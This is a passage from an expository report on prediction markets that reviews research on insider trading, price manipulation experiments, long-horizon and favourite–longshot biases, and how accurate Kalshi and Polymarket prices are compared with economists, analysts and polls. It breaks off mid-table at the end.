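The argument for welcoming insiders is that their trades make prices more accurate. Fishman and Hagerty (1992), in *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices*, showed that insider trading can make prices less accurate if other people respond by doing less research.

In their model, analysts can pay for a rough estimate of what a share is worth, and an insider gets a better estimate for free. Informed traders all limit their orders because large ones move the price against them. A dealer sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders, including those from uninformed traders. When the insider is allowed to trade, analysts expect smaller profits and some stop paying for research. The insider then holds a larger share of the information and faces less competition, so his trades reveal less of what he knows.

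Suppose the insider knows the share's value exactly, and each analyst's research halves the analyst's own uncertainty about it. Working through the model gives these results, with uncertainty measured by the variance that remains for someone who sees only the price:

| Cost of research | Analysts without insider | Uncertainty left | Analysts with insider | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
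| Low | 10 | 23% | 6 | 25% |
| Medium | 4 | 43% | 0 | 50% |
| High | 1 | 75% | 0 | 50% |

An insider who trades alone removes only half of the uncertainty, because he limits his orders to protect his profit. If the ten analysts in the first row had all stayed, his arrival would have cut the uncertainty to 19%, but four of them quit, and the price becomes slightly less accurate than it was without him. In the last row only one analyst was working on the question, so the price becomes clearly more accurate when somebody who knows the answer replaces her.

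Fishman and Hagerty conclude that insiders are most likely to harm accuracy when research is cheap, uninformed trading is heavy and the insider's advantage is modest, because many analysts would otherwise compete in those conditions. Their result weakens if analysts' costs differ widely, because those with low costs stay. It fails in a model by Thomas George (1988), where traders ignore the effect of their own orders on the price. Fishman and Hagerty think their own assumption is more realistic, since insiders tend to trade on a large scale. Among 320 insiders whom US regulators prosecuted, the median accounted for 11% of the day's trading in the share, and the average was 42%.

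They modelled shares, whereas an event contract has only two possible values. If the result carries over to event contracts, insiders do the most good on questions that nobody can research, such as the name of a surprise halftime guest. The harm is more likely on popular questions that reward research, such as whether a bill will pass.

Leland (1992), in *Insider Trading*, modeled who gains and loses from insider trading when a company issues more shares and invests more at a higher share price. With insider trading, the price contains more information and investment tends to be higher. But ordinary orders move the price more, and outside investors and people who trade for other reasons end up worse off. In his base case, outside investors' welfare falls by more than half. Society as a whole loses slightly if the company invests the same amount whatever the price, and gains if investment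 responds to the price even modestly.

Outsiders in Leland's model can't change how much research they do, so the model leaves out the damage that Fishman and Hagerty found. His result still gives a useful test for event contracts. These contracts don't finance investment, so a more accurate price is valuable only if it helps someone make a better decision, as when a hurricane forecast leads people to evacuate.

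### Why profit is a poor sign of skill

An insider who pays 17 cents for a contract that is certain to pay $1 gains 83 cents, nearly five times the stake. Fay, who pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60, expects to gain 20%. Under Kelly's formula, the insider would stake all his money and Fay a fifth of hers. The insider's money would grow 5.9-fold in one bet, while Fay's would grow about 2% a bet and take about 88 bets to grow as much.

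Luck can produce the same profit as inside information. If 1,000 people who know nothing each buy a 17-cent contract, and the prices are right, about 170 of them will make a profit of nearly five times their stake. A list of the biggest winners therefore mixes insiders and lucky gamblers with skilled forecasters. Steady profits over many unrelated questions are better evidence of skill, because few people can have inside knowledge of all of them.

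This also weakens the argument that money, and therefore influence over prices, moves to accurate traders. An insider who turns $1,000 into $5,900 has nearly six times Fay's influence on the next question he bets on, even if he knows nothing about it.

### Slow questions

A forecaster's return also depends on how long she has to wait. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, is really worth 55, and resolves in three years. The expected gain is 10% over the three years, or about 3.2% a year. A bond that yields 4% pays better and carries far less risk. At that yield, the contract has to be underpriced by more than about 6 cents before buying it beats buying the bond. If it resolves in ten years, it has to be underpriced by more than about 24 cents.

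The distortion is worse for contracts with extreme prices. Suppose a three-year contract is worth 5 cents but costs 8. A trader can profit by paying 92 cents for a No contract worth 95, but this earns only about 1.1% a year. If the same contract cost 2 cents, a buyer would expect to more than double her money. Traders therefore correct prices that are too low but leave many that are too high, which makes unlikely events look more likely than they are. For the same reason, very likely events look less likely than they are. In a study of 1,787 markets, Lionel Page and Robert Clemen (2013) found this bias towards 50%, and it was stronger for events further in the future.

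Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. If a platform paid 4%, the first contract would return about 7% a year. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested the idea with simulated traders run by large language models. The traders put 75% of their wealth into a market that resolved in four days, but 17% into one that resolved in two years. When the two-year market paid interest, they put in 62%, and about 83% of the loss in accuracy disappeared.

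The simulated traders may not behave like real people. The long wait biased their prices by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with the 5 to 11 points that Page and Clemen found in real markets. Paying interest also can't make a slow question exciting. In late March 2024, gamblers had staked £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer and £227,421 on a single minor match in progress, according to Works in Progress. So Fay has fewer uninformed traders to win from on slow questions, and an insider could turn up at any time while her money is tied up. The insider can wait until the week before the announcement and avoid most of the cost of tying up money.

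### Insiders who can change the answer

Some insiders know the outcome because they decide it. Suppose a minister's aide controls whether an announcement goes out on Friday or the following Monday. The market price implies an 83% chance of Friday, so contracts on "No" cost 17 cents each, and 20,000 of them are on offer. The aide buys them all for $3,400, delays the announcement until Monday and collects $20,000.

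Economists call this moral hazard, because the bet gives the aide a reason to behave worse. It harms forecasters as well as the public. A skilled forecaster who had studied the ministry's habits could have had good reason to expect Friday, and would have lost money because the aide changed the outcome. A more active market increases the danger, since the money that uninformed traders lose rewards tampering as well as research.

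*Guidance For Use Of Prediction Markets* (Edelstein 2026) summarizes Macey and Enriques's proposed rule as "trade what you know, not what you control". Macey and Enriques compare the problem to life insurance. The law bars people from insuring a stranger's life in order to remove the temptation to murder, rather than rely on punishing the murderer afterwards.

Even an insider who can't change the event may be able to delay the news. Inside information is worth money only until other people have it, so an employee who discovers that a product will be late has a reason to keep quiet while he buys contracts. Fay has the same reason to hide her research. According to Bayesian Investor Blog (2007), the law professor Michael Abramowicz worried that prediction markets would discourage people from publishing what they know, and proposed incentives to counteract this. The delay may be brief when a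 trader has bought all she wants, because she then gains by persuading everyone else. But the aide in the example has to keep his secret until the deadline passes.

### Why the damage may be limited

Most insiders know the answer to only one question, or a few. An Army sergeant with secret plans for one operation has no advantage on elections or interest rates, while a forecaster can work on hundreds of questions. She can also learn to avoid the risky ones, such as those that a single person or committee decides in private, especially just before the announcement. A question about where a hurricane will land is safer, because nobody knows the answer in advance. If forecasters can tell the two kinds apart, insiders will drive them out of some markets and have little effect on the others. Forecasters will then also stay away from some markets where no insider turns up.

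In a comment thread on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, one reader argued that outside analysts have no reason to take part, because they either trade against insiders who know more or bet on random outcomes and lose on average after fees. But an analyst can know more than the other traders without having secrets. Another reader gave the example of someone who has carefully read the published research on nuclear fusion.

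The price also reaches the right answer faster when there are more insiders. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, doubling the share of insiders from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the gap between the bid and the ask, but the price then takes a quarter as long to reflect nearly all of their information. Leland notes that trading may be easier with many competing insiders than with only a few.

Stock markets provide some evidence that insiders' trades move prices. *An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading* (1992) used cases from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that shares moved by an average of 3% more than expected on days when insiders traded. Hanson told Fortune (2026) that insider trading is "rampant" in stock markets, which continue to operate despite it. But shareholders also gain from company earnings, which gives uninformed traders a reason to stay that event contracts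 lack.

Sponsors can help more directly. Suppose Fay moves the probability from 50% to 60% under Hanson's scoring rule, and an insider then moves it to 99%. If the event happens, Fay earns $18.2 and the insider earns $50.1. The sponsor pays all of the insider's profit, so Fay no longer has to fear trading against someone better informed.

She still has to trade before the insider does. If he moves the probability from 50% to 99% before she arrives, he takes $68.3 out of a maximum of $69.3, and her research earns almost nothing. The sponsor may not mind, because it gets an almost certain answer for the same price. But forecasters who expect this to happen often will stop doing the research, and the sponsor will then lose their forecasts on questions with no insider.

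The reward must also be large enough to attract good forecasters. Whitaker and Mazlish think large trading firms would want profits in the millions. They point out that a sponsor has to reward many traders, whereas a company that wants a forecast can pay a single team. The company would also get the team's reasoning, which a market price doesn't provide.

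## Experiments: can a trader push the price and keep it there?

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that traders who push a price towards a figure they want the public to see can make a market more accurate. They treat a manipulator as in effect one more uninformed trader, whose losses give other traders a reason to do more research.

### How a manipulator could improve the price

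Their model adapts one that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Fay and the uninformed traders place orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total, as in Fishman and Hagerty's model. Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator, here called Max, who has a target price. He wants to profit from trading, but he also bears a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the price and his target, so he will give up money to narrow the gap.

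Suppose everyone knows that Max likes high prices and buys 5,000 contracts on average. The market maker subtracts 5,000 from total orders before interpreting them, so Max's average buying doesn't affect the price. But Max's target varies, and he sometimes buys 10,000 contracts and sometimes none. The market maker can't predict this variation, so it adds error to the price. It also hides Fay's orders, which lets her buy more before the price adjusts.

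In Kyle's model, Fay's expected profit is half the typical error her research finds, multiplied by the typical size of everyone else's unpredictable orders. Suppose her research costs $300 and typically finds an error of 10 cents. If the uninformed traders' orders typically swing by 4,000 contracts, she expects to earn $200, so she doesn't do the research. If Max's orders swing by another 5,000, the combined swing is about 6,400 contracts and she expects to earn $320, so she does the research and the price reflects part of what she learns. If she would have done the research anyway, she trades more to match the extra noise, and the price is as accurate as it was without Max.

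The argument depends on how much money the other traders have. The model assumes they care only about expected profit and can trade as much as they like. Fay's typical order here would be about 6,400 contracts, or $3,200 at 50 cents each. Under Kelly's formula, she would need $16,000 to stake that much on a 10-cent error. If she has only $1,000, most of Max's effect on the price remains.

Whether manipulation harms accuracy also depends on what ordinary traders know. According to an announcement of Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), the first version of the paper, these traders are assumed to be uncertain about the manipulator's target. They must still be right about it on average. If they expect the manipulator to push the price up and he pushes it down, the market maker's correction makes the error worse. Knowledge Problem's blog post *Deep-pocketed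 Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend* accepts the argument for the longer run but points out that it is hard to tell a manipulator from someone who sincerely disagrees with the market.

### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, experimenters know the right answer and can calculate the price that a perfect reasoner would set. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reviews the early experiments. In one from 2006, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter had people trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. They told each half of the traders a different amount that it would not pay, so together the traders knew the answer, but no one knew it alone. In some markets, certain traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew that these traders wanted to push the price up and allowed for it, so the manipulation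 failed.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers, who watched the prices and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a hint that was right two times out of three. Some traders also earned a bonus based on how many observers guessed a value that the experimenters had chosen without regard to the truth. These traders tried to move prices, but the observers guessed as accurately as in markets without such traders.

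In both earlier experiments, manipulators lost their own money on bad trades, and each did better if the others took the losses needed to move the price. Deck and colleagues removed both restraints. In each of 20 three-minute rounds, eight traders each received 300 units of money and a hint about whether a contract would pay 100 or 0. Each hint favouring 100 doubled the odds of that outcome, and each hint favouring 0 halved them. If five hints favoured 100 and three favoured 0, the odds were 4 to 1 and the ideal price was 80. Forecasters, who could not trade, watched the market and divided 100 units between the two outcomes.

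In one session, a single manipulator who knew the answer and held a third of all the cash joined 16 of the 20 rounds. The experimenters ignored his trading losses and paid him based only on how much money forecasters put on the wrong outcome. The other participants knew that he might be present but not when. In a separate session without a manipulator, the experimenters gave the ordinary traders the same extra cash to check whether money alone changed the results. In this table, a correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers moved in perfect step, and 0 means that they were unrelated.

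| Session | Correlation of market price with ideal price | Correlation of forecasters' investments with ideal price |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No manipulator, extra cash | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Manipulator in 16 of 20 rounds | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.08, depending on the forecasters' experience |

The manipulators made the price useless to forecasters. Forecasters new to the experiment even tended to back the wrong outcome. The manipulators had no common method, but prices stayed closer to 50 when manipulators were active. They took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the offers, so the balance between outstanding buy and sell offers still contained information. The five forecasters who earned the most followed that balance, while the five who earned the least followed the price.

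Porter worked on all three experiments, so the change in results probably comes from the design. Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulator. He had far more money than anyone else, he didn't mind losing it, and nobody knew which way he would push. The 2006 experiment differed on all three points, so we can't tell which mattered most. Each version also ran only once, with eight ordinary traders, and a different group might have done better.

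Neither result tests the central step in Hanson and Oprea's argument, that a manipulator's losses attract research. The experimenters handed out the hints free and fixed the number of traders, so no outsider could see a bad price and come in to correct it. The argument also assumes that manipulators lose money, but Deck and colleagues' manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, helped by knowing the answer, while the ordinary traders lost 9% of their money on average. In a 2010 experiment by Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz, an uninformed robot that bought early and sold late whatever the price also made money, although it raised average prices only in some conditions and had no significant effect on the final price.

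A manipulator can also do harm without moving the price, if people stop trusting it. In *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022), participants acting as managers watched a market and then voted on a policy. They made too little use of the information in the price when manipulators were in the market, and they chose worse policies when they merely suspected manipulation, even if no manipulator was there. Hanson's argument therefore depends on the public, as well as the traders, knowing how much to discount a price.

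### Bets at the racetrack and in an election market

Experimenters have also placed misleading bets in markets that other people run. At a racetrack, the odds on a horse depend on its share of all the money bet, so a large bet makes the horse look more likely to win. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, chose pairs of horses with similar odds, bet $500 or $1,000 on one horse in each pair, and cancelled the bet before the race, so any difference that remained had to come from other bettors. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero. Some bettors apparently took the large bet as information and others didn't, and their effects roughly cancelled out.

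Racetrack bettors have good reason to ignore an early bet, because a well-informed bettor would wait until the last minute to keep others from copying the bet and reducing the payout. An event contract fixes the payout at the time of purchase, so an insider has less reason to wait and an early order is more believable.

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, used the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa that limits each trader's stake to $500. During the 2000 presidential campaign, the exchange ran one market on who would win the popular vote and another on the candidates' vote shares. One of the researchers traded on 11 evenings, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to favour. Four of those evenings included trades in both markets, so there were 15 trades in all, totalling $3,116,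 or about 2% of the total volume. A typical trade equalled 28% of an average day's trading in the winner market and 181% in the vote-share market.

The pushes had a better chance in the evening, because few people were trading and it was hard to rule out late news. Prices rose by about 4% in the first half hour, but half of the rise was gone within two hours and all of it within twelve. When the researchers traded in only one market, the other barely moved, so traders apparently didn't take the push for news about the candidates. Pushes made in both markets at once, or late in the campaign, lasted about a day.

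This is good evidence that a small push fades quickly in a presidential election market, where about a thousand active traders also had polls and constant news. It isn't strong evidence that no trace remains, because a price can drift several points over a few weeks, and 11 evenings were too few to separate that drift from a lasting effect of half a point. A brief push may still be enough for some manipulators, since it can get a headline.

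### Random pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, dealt with the problem of drift by using many markets at once. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bought Yes in the first group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought No in the second until it fell by five points, and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and checked again after 60 days. News can move the price in any one market, but with hundreds of markets assigned at random, it should affect the groups equally, so a lasting difference between them must come from the trades.

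| Time since the push | Gap between the Yes and No groups | Share of the push reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Other traders pushed the prices back, quickly at first and then more slowly. More than half of the original gap was still there after two months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 8 points for the remaining gap. This estimate includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where an old push could no longer affect the price. In the other 771, the gap was 5.9 points and 41% of the push had reversed.

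Rasooly and Rozzi explain the pattern with a model of traders who dislike risk and have limited money. After a push, each trader shifts some money towards the side that has become cheaper, but nobody bets enough to undo the whole push. In simulations where traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, about 40% of the push reverses with 11 traders and 82% with 61. The push lasts longer if traders take the price itself as evidence. When they move their beliefs 80% of the way towards the market price, only 16% of the push reverses, and when they adopt the price as their belief, none of it does.

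The model implies that a market should resist manipulation better if it has more traders or if its traders can get a probability from another source. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this by comparing how much of the price push had been reversed after a week in different kinds of market.

| Feature of the market | Reversed in markets with the feature | Reversed in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
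| The same question was on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

All the differences go in the predicted direction, but only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers didn't assign these features at random, so a busy market may differ in other ways, such as having an easier question. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the push had reversed after a week.

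Another reason Manifold markets are easy to push is that almost nobody gains by correcting them. The site's software takes the other side of every trade, as in Hanson's scoring rule, and a push stays in the price until somebody trades against it. Traders used mana, a play currency they could convert into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where a push would have cost more than 200 mana. At that limit, in a market priced at 50%, the pricing formula gives whoever undoes the push an expected gain of about 10 mana, or 10 cents for a charity. The experiment shows that errors can last for months when correcting them pays so little, but it is weaker evidence about markets where correcting them would pay for a day's work.

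Rasooly and Rozzi ran a follow-up with real money. In late 2024 Manifold had opened some markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which traders could exchange for dollars at about one to one. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the researchers pushed the prices in 110 of these markets by four points, half up and half down, with no control group. The gap between the two groups fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six days, by which time 42% of the push had reversed. They planned to follow the markets for seven days, but Manifold suspended most of them on the last day of data collection.

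Prices seemed to recover faster in this experiment, but the sample is too small to be sure. The gap after six days could plausibly have been from about 2 to 7.5 points. The Sweepcash markets were also busier than the average market in the first experiment. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, reversal was 43% for Sweepcash and 51% for mana, so real money made no obvious difference at these small stakes. The average push cost $15.72, and undoing it in a market priced at 50% would have earned about 60 cents.

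The researchers think their results somewhat understate the danger, because they pushed each market only once. A manipulator could push again whenever the price recovered, vary the size of the orders, and post comments to support them. But the pushes were small enough to look plausible, and someone who moved a price from 50% to 90% without any news would probably meet more resistance.

### What might happen in a large market

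None of these experiments pushed the price in a market with millions of dollars at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a push of the same size would last longer in such a market, because it would cost other traders more to undo and because they would take an expensive order as a sign of good information. In their own data, markets with more traders and more trading recovered faster, which suggests the opposite, but the largest of these markets had only 300 traders.

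Suppose a market follows the same pricing formula but is 1 million times the size of the Manifold markets that were most expensive to move in the first experiment, so that pushing the price from 50% to 55% costs $2 million. Undoing the push takes about $1.8 million and earns about $95,000 on average. That is enough to interest a professional trading firm, unlike the 10 cents or so to be earned in the original markets. But under Kelly's formula, a trader who is sure that the true chance is 50% should stake at most 9% of her wealth, so she would need at least $20 million to undo the push alone. Several smaller traders could do it together if they all believed that the price was wrong.

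In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market in which software traders with budgets of $100 to $1,000 each bet alongside a "whale" who has much more money and consistently misjudges the contract's value. The whale's effect on the price grows with his share of the money multiplied by the size of his error. If the price were the wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs, a whale with 30% of the money who overvalued the contract by 20 cents would raise the price by 6 cents. The price then recovers, but more slowly if the other traders follow the market price or are reluctant to change their minds.

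The recovery depends on the assumption that each software trader receives a new reading of public opinion at every step, with random errors but right on average. Polls give election traders something similar. Traders betting on a secret military operation or a committee's private decision have no such source, and they know that a large order may come from an insider. Insiders may therefore make manipulation easier in these markets, because other traders have good reason to follow a sudden price jump instead of correcting it.

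## Track records: how accurate the prices are against other forecasts

Prices can be poor forecasts even when nobody has manipulated them. Researchers have tested how accurate prices are by comparing them with outcomes and with forecasts of similar events by economists, analysts, pollsters and teams of volunteers.

### Why fair comparisons are hard

In March 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices had been right 90.4% of the time a month before resolution, counting a price as right if it was on the correct side of 50 cents. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) explain in *Whether Is Not When* that this figure means little because 74% of the Yes/No markets Polymarket had settled by September 2026 resolved No. Someone who always answered No would have been right 74% of the time.

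Timing can also bias a comparison in the market's favour. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, found that the average error of Kalshi's prices shrank steadily over a market's last ten days and then dropped steeply on the final day. A closing price therefore has an advantage over a survey from the week before, so a study should use the price from the moment the rival forecast was published.

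The cleanest test would compare both methods on the same questions, but they often share too few. Dan Schwarz, the former Metaculus technology chief who wrote the Asterisk analysis, could not find enough shared questions to compare the real-money exchanges with Metaculus or Manifold. He concluded that the exchanges may well be more accurate than older methods, but that this has not been demonstrated.

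### Economists, analysts and election models

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff working paper, tests Kalshi's prices against forecasts that central bankers already use. Kalshi lists several contracts with different thresholds for each economic figure, and the gaps between their prices give a probability for each range. In July 2025, for example, a contract on the Fed's interest rate being above 4% that December cost 40 cents, and one on a rate above 4.25% cost 22 cents, which implied an 18% chance of a rate between the two.

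The researchers took the median of each set of probabilities on the day of the announcement. They compared the medians for inflation and unemployment with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of economists, and those for interest rates with futures contracts traded by banks and funds. The data start in 2022, and the errors are in percentage points.

| Figure | Rival forecast | Rival's average error | Kalshi's average error |
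|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | Bloomberg consensus | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | Bloomberg consensus | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment | Bloomberg consensus | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate | Futures | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi's advantage on headline inflation is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and there is no reliable difference on core inflation or unemployment. Kalshi has a perfect record on interest rates, but its advantage over futures comes from a single meeting in September 2024, when traders saw a real chance of either a quarter-point or a half-point cut. Kalshi's prices leaned towards the half-point cut, which the Fed made. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's average error was close to that of the professionals in the New York Fed's survey.

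Kalshi's prices are about as accurate as professional forecasters' predictions. The prices' practical advantage is that they move within minutes of news and show how likely each outcome is, whereas a survey gives one figure every few weeks. Kalshi also lists contracts on economic growth, core inflation and unemployment, for which the researchers knew of no other market.

Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, report a larger advantage over Wall Street analysts. In September 2025 Polymarket began listing contracts on whether a company's quarterly earnings would beat the average analyst forecast, as it stood when the contract opened. The researchers studied 299 of these contracts over two months. One day before the announcement, the price was on the correct side of 50 cents in 77% of cases, while analysts got 62% right. Gómez-Cram gives the market's figure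 as 78% in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*

The comparison is weaker than those percentages suggest, because 74% of the companies beat the forecast. Companies usually do, and the standard explanation is that analysts keep their forecasts low to please managers, who like to announce good news. A trader who always bought Yes would have been right about 74% of the time, so the prices beat this rule by only about ten companies out of 294. A week ahead, the prices were right 68% of the time, which is worse than the rule.

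The analysts' 62% was also measured indirectly. The researchers counted an analyst as predicting a beat if she raised her forecast after the contract opened, and a miss if she lowered it. They could do this for only 171 announcements.

The better evidence in this study comes from share prices, which should react only to news that investors didn't expect. The gap between the outcome and the Polymarket price explained 4.0% of the variation in how shares moved on announcement day, and the gap between actual earnings and analysts' forecasts explained 3.6%. Together they explained 5.8%, so the Polymarket prices contained some information that the analysts' forecasts lacked. Polymarket prices also tended to change before analysts' forecasts did. When Tesla announced strong deliveries in October 2025, the price of a bet that it would beat earnings forecasts rose from 44 to 80 cents in under an hour.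 Analysts raised their forecasts afterwards, but Tesla's earnings fell short.

Prediction markets also did well in the 2024 US elections. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), Kalshi and Polymarket were both more accurate than every poll-based model in the national presidential race and had the two best scores in every state. But prices for individual House districts, which Kalshi listed for only six days, were less accurate because few people traded them. On control of the House, a trader who bet on the polling site FiveThirtyEight's forecast against Kalshi's prices would have earned 32 cents per dollar staked.

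Elections provide less evidence than the number of contests suggests. Donald Trump won all seven of the closest states, so a forecaster with a single opinion, that he was slightly favoured everywhere, would have been right seven times. According to Gomez-Cram, Polymarket put his chance of winning at about 55% on the eve of the vote, and Kalshi put it at about 52%. A 55% forecast for the winner has a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss.

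### Long shots cost too much

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan studied Kalshi's prices from its launch in 2021 to April 2025. They recorded up to 11 daily prices for each of 46,282 contracts and counted the Yes and No sides separately, for 313,972 prices in all. Events with higher prices generally happened more often, but cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones won slightly more often. Economists call this pattern, also seen in horse racing, the favourite–longshot bias.

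People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% of the stake on average, although its price is only two points too high. A 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time returns about 3% on average. Someone who uses the prices only as forecasts will seldom care about a two-point error, unless the question is about a rare disaster, where a 5-cent price on a 3% risk overstates the danger by two-thirds.

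The cost of tying up money for years can't explain this bias, because all the prices come from the last ten days of each market. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. When they sorted contracts into five groups by trading volume, the bias appeared in every group. By one measure, it was less than half as strong in early 2025 as in 2024.

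### What a 70-cent price means

If the bias were the same everywhere, readers could correct for it. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, shows that it depends on the subject and the time left. Le used 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, up to the end of 2025. For each subject and period, Le estimated a number *b* that links the price to how often the event happened:

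odds of the event = (odds implied by the price)^*b*

This leaves out a second term for any general lean towards Yes or No. If *b* is 1, readers can treat the price as the probability. If it is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents. Among political contracts on Kalshi with two days to a week left, *b* was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising that to the power 1.83 gives odds of 4.7, or a probability of about 83%.

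The same calculation, applied to Le's other estimates for Kalshi, gives the approximate chance that a 70-cent contract paid out:

| Subject | Last hour | 1–2 days left | 2–7 days left | Over a month left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 74% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 69% | 73% | 76% |
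| Entertainment | 67% | 67% | 71% | 69% |

In the final week, most prices are within a few points of how often the events actually happen, but political prices are consistently too close to 50%. Polymarket's political prices have the same bias. This is a problem for the case for prediction markets, since politics is one of the subjects where people outside the market might use the forecasts. But political prices also had the best Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119 against 0.185 for sport, because they better separated events that happened from events that didn't. A reader who knows about the bias can get a good forecast by moving the price further from 50%.

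The exact corrections are uncertain because a few big events account for much of the political trading, and all the trades on one event share its outcome. After allowing for this, Le found that roughly half of the variation in *b* was statistical noise.

Le also found that large trades in Kalshi's political markets took place at less accurate prices than single-contract trades, with *b* at 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. Theory predicts the opposite, because people with good information should trade in larger amounts. The difference wasn't reliable on Polymarket, and nobody has established why it arose on Kalshi.

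The two studies disagree about politics, where Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker bias than in most subjects. They used one price a day for each contract, and about two-thirds of those prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. Le counted every trade between 5 and 95 cents, which gives much more weight to popular contracts and mid-range prices.

### Prices as warnings

Newspapers and intelligence analysts have started to use prediction market prices as early warnings. Fan and colleagues tested these prices on 208 unscheduled events such as wars, strikes and ceasefires. They dated each event by its first public report and looked up the price of its most heavily traded contract. For comparison, they used 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions by central banks.

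| Time before the event became public | Unscheduled events priced at 50 cents or more | Central-bank decisions priced at 50 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |

The results varied a lot by type of event. One day ahead, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls but 32 cents for military strikes.

These figures don't show that the prices were wrong. Suppose ten crises each carry a 30% chance of a strike. A perfect forecaster would price all ten at 30 cents, and if three strikes followed, this test would count all three as misses. The study also included only events that happened, and it didn't test whether any other forecaster did better. It does show that a reader who waits for the price to pass 50 cents will miss many strikes.

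Much of the difficulty is in predicting when an event will happen. A week before the US strike on Iran on February 28, 2026, a contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents and one on a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely but didn't expect it so soon. Fan and colleagues combined the prices for all of each question's deadlines into a forecast of when the event would happen. They found that only about an eighth of the information in the prices was about timing, and the rest was about whether the event would happen at all.

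Reading contracts with different deadlines together gives somewhat better warnings than watching a single contract. When the researchers set the alarm level low enough to catch half of the events that were less than a week away, 26.5% of the warnings from the combined contracts were right, compared with 21.1% from a single contract. Most warnings were false alarms with either method.

### Does more money make prices more accurate?

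In theory, more uninformed money pays for more research and so produces better prices. Schwarz tested this on his 6,797 potentially useful markets. Among the roughly one quarter that lasted at least 90 days, markets with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, he found no statistically significant link between trading volume and accuracy. One explanation he offers is that the busiest markets are on entertaining subjects, and experts need time to arrive. Another is that a few people with large stakes account for much of the volume, so a busy market may not have many traders.

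Other studies give mixed results on whether more trading improves forecasts. Fan and colleagues found no sign that contracts with more trading gave earlier warnings, but the thinly traded House district markets were less accurate than contests with more trading. Extra money seems to help markets that would otherwise have very little, or that stay open long enough for experts to find them, but there is little sign that it helps elsewhere.

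The boom in trading hasn't done much for the useful questions. Trading on the markets Schwarz counts as useful peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and was somewhat lower in early 2026, even though total trading had multiplied. Trading on the median useful market fell from $81,000 to $42,000. Accuracy on these questions improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving.

### Prediction polls and small teams

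The best direct comparison with another method comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and assigned them to play-money markets or prediction polls. Each season, the top 2% of each group became "superforecasters" and then worked with one another.

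In the final season, four groups forecast the same 136 questions, most of them geopolitical. Poll participants worked in teams, and an algorithm combined their forecasts, giving more weight to participants with good records. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 2, twice the range used above.

| Method | Larger crowd | Small elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
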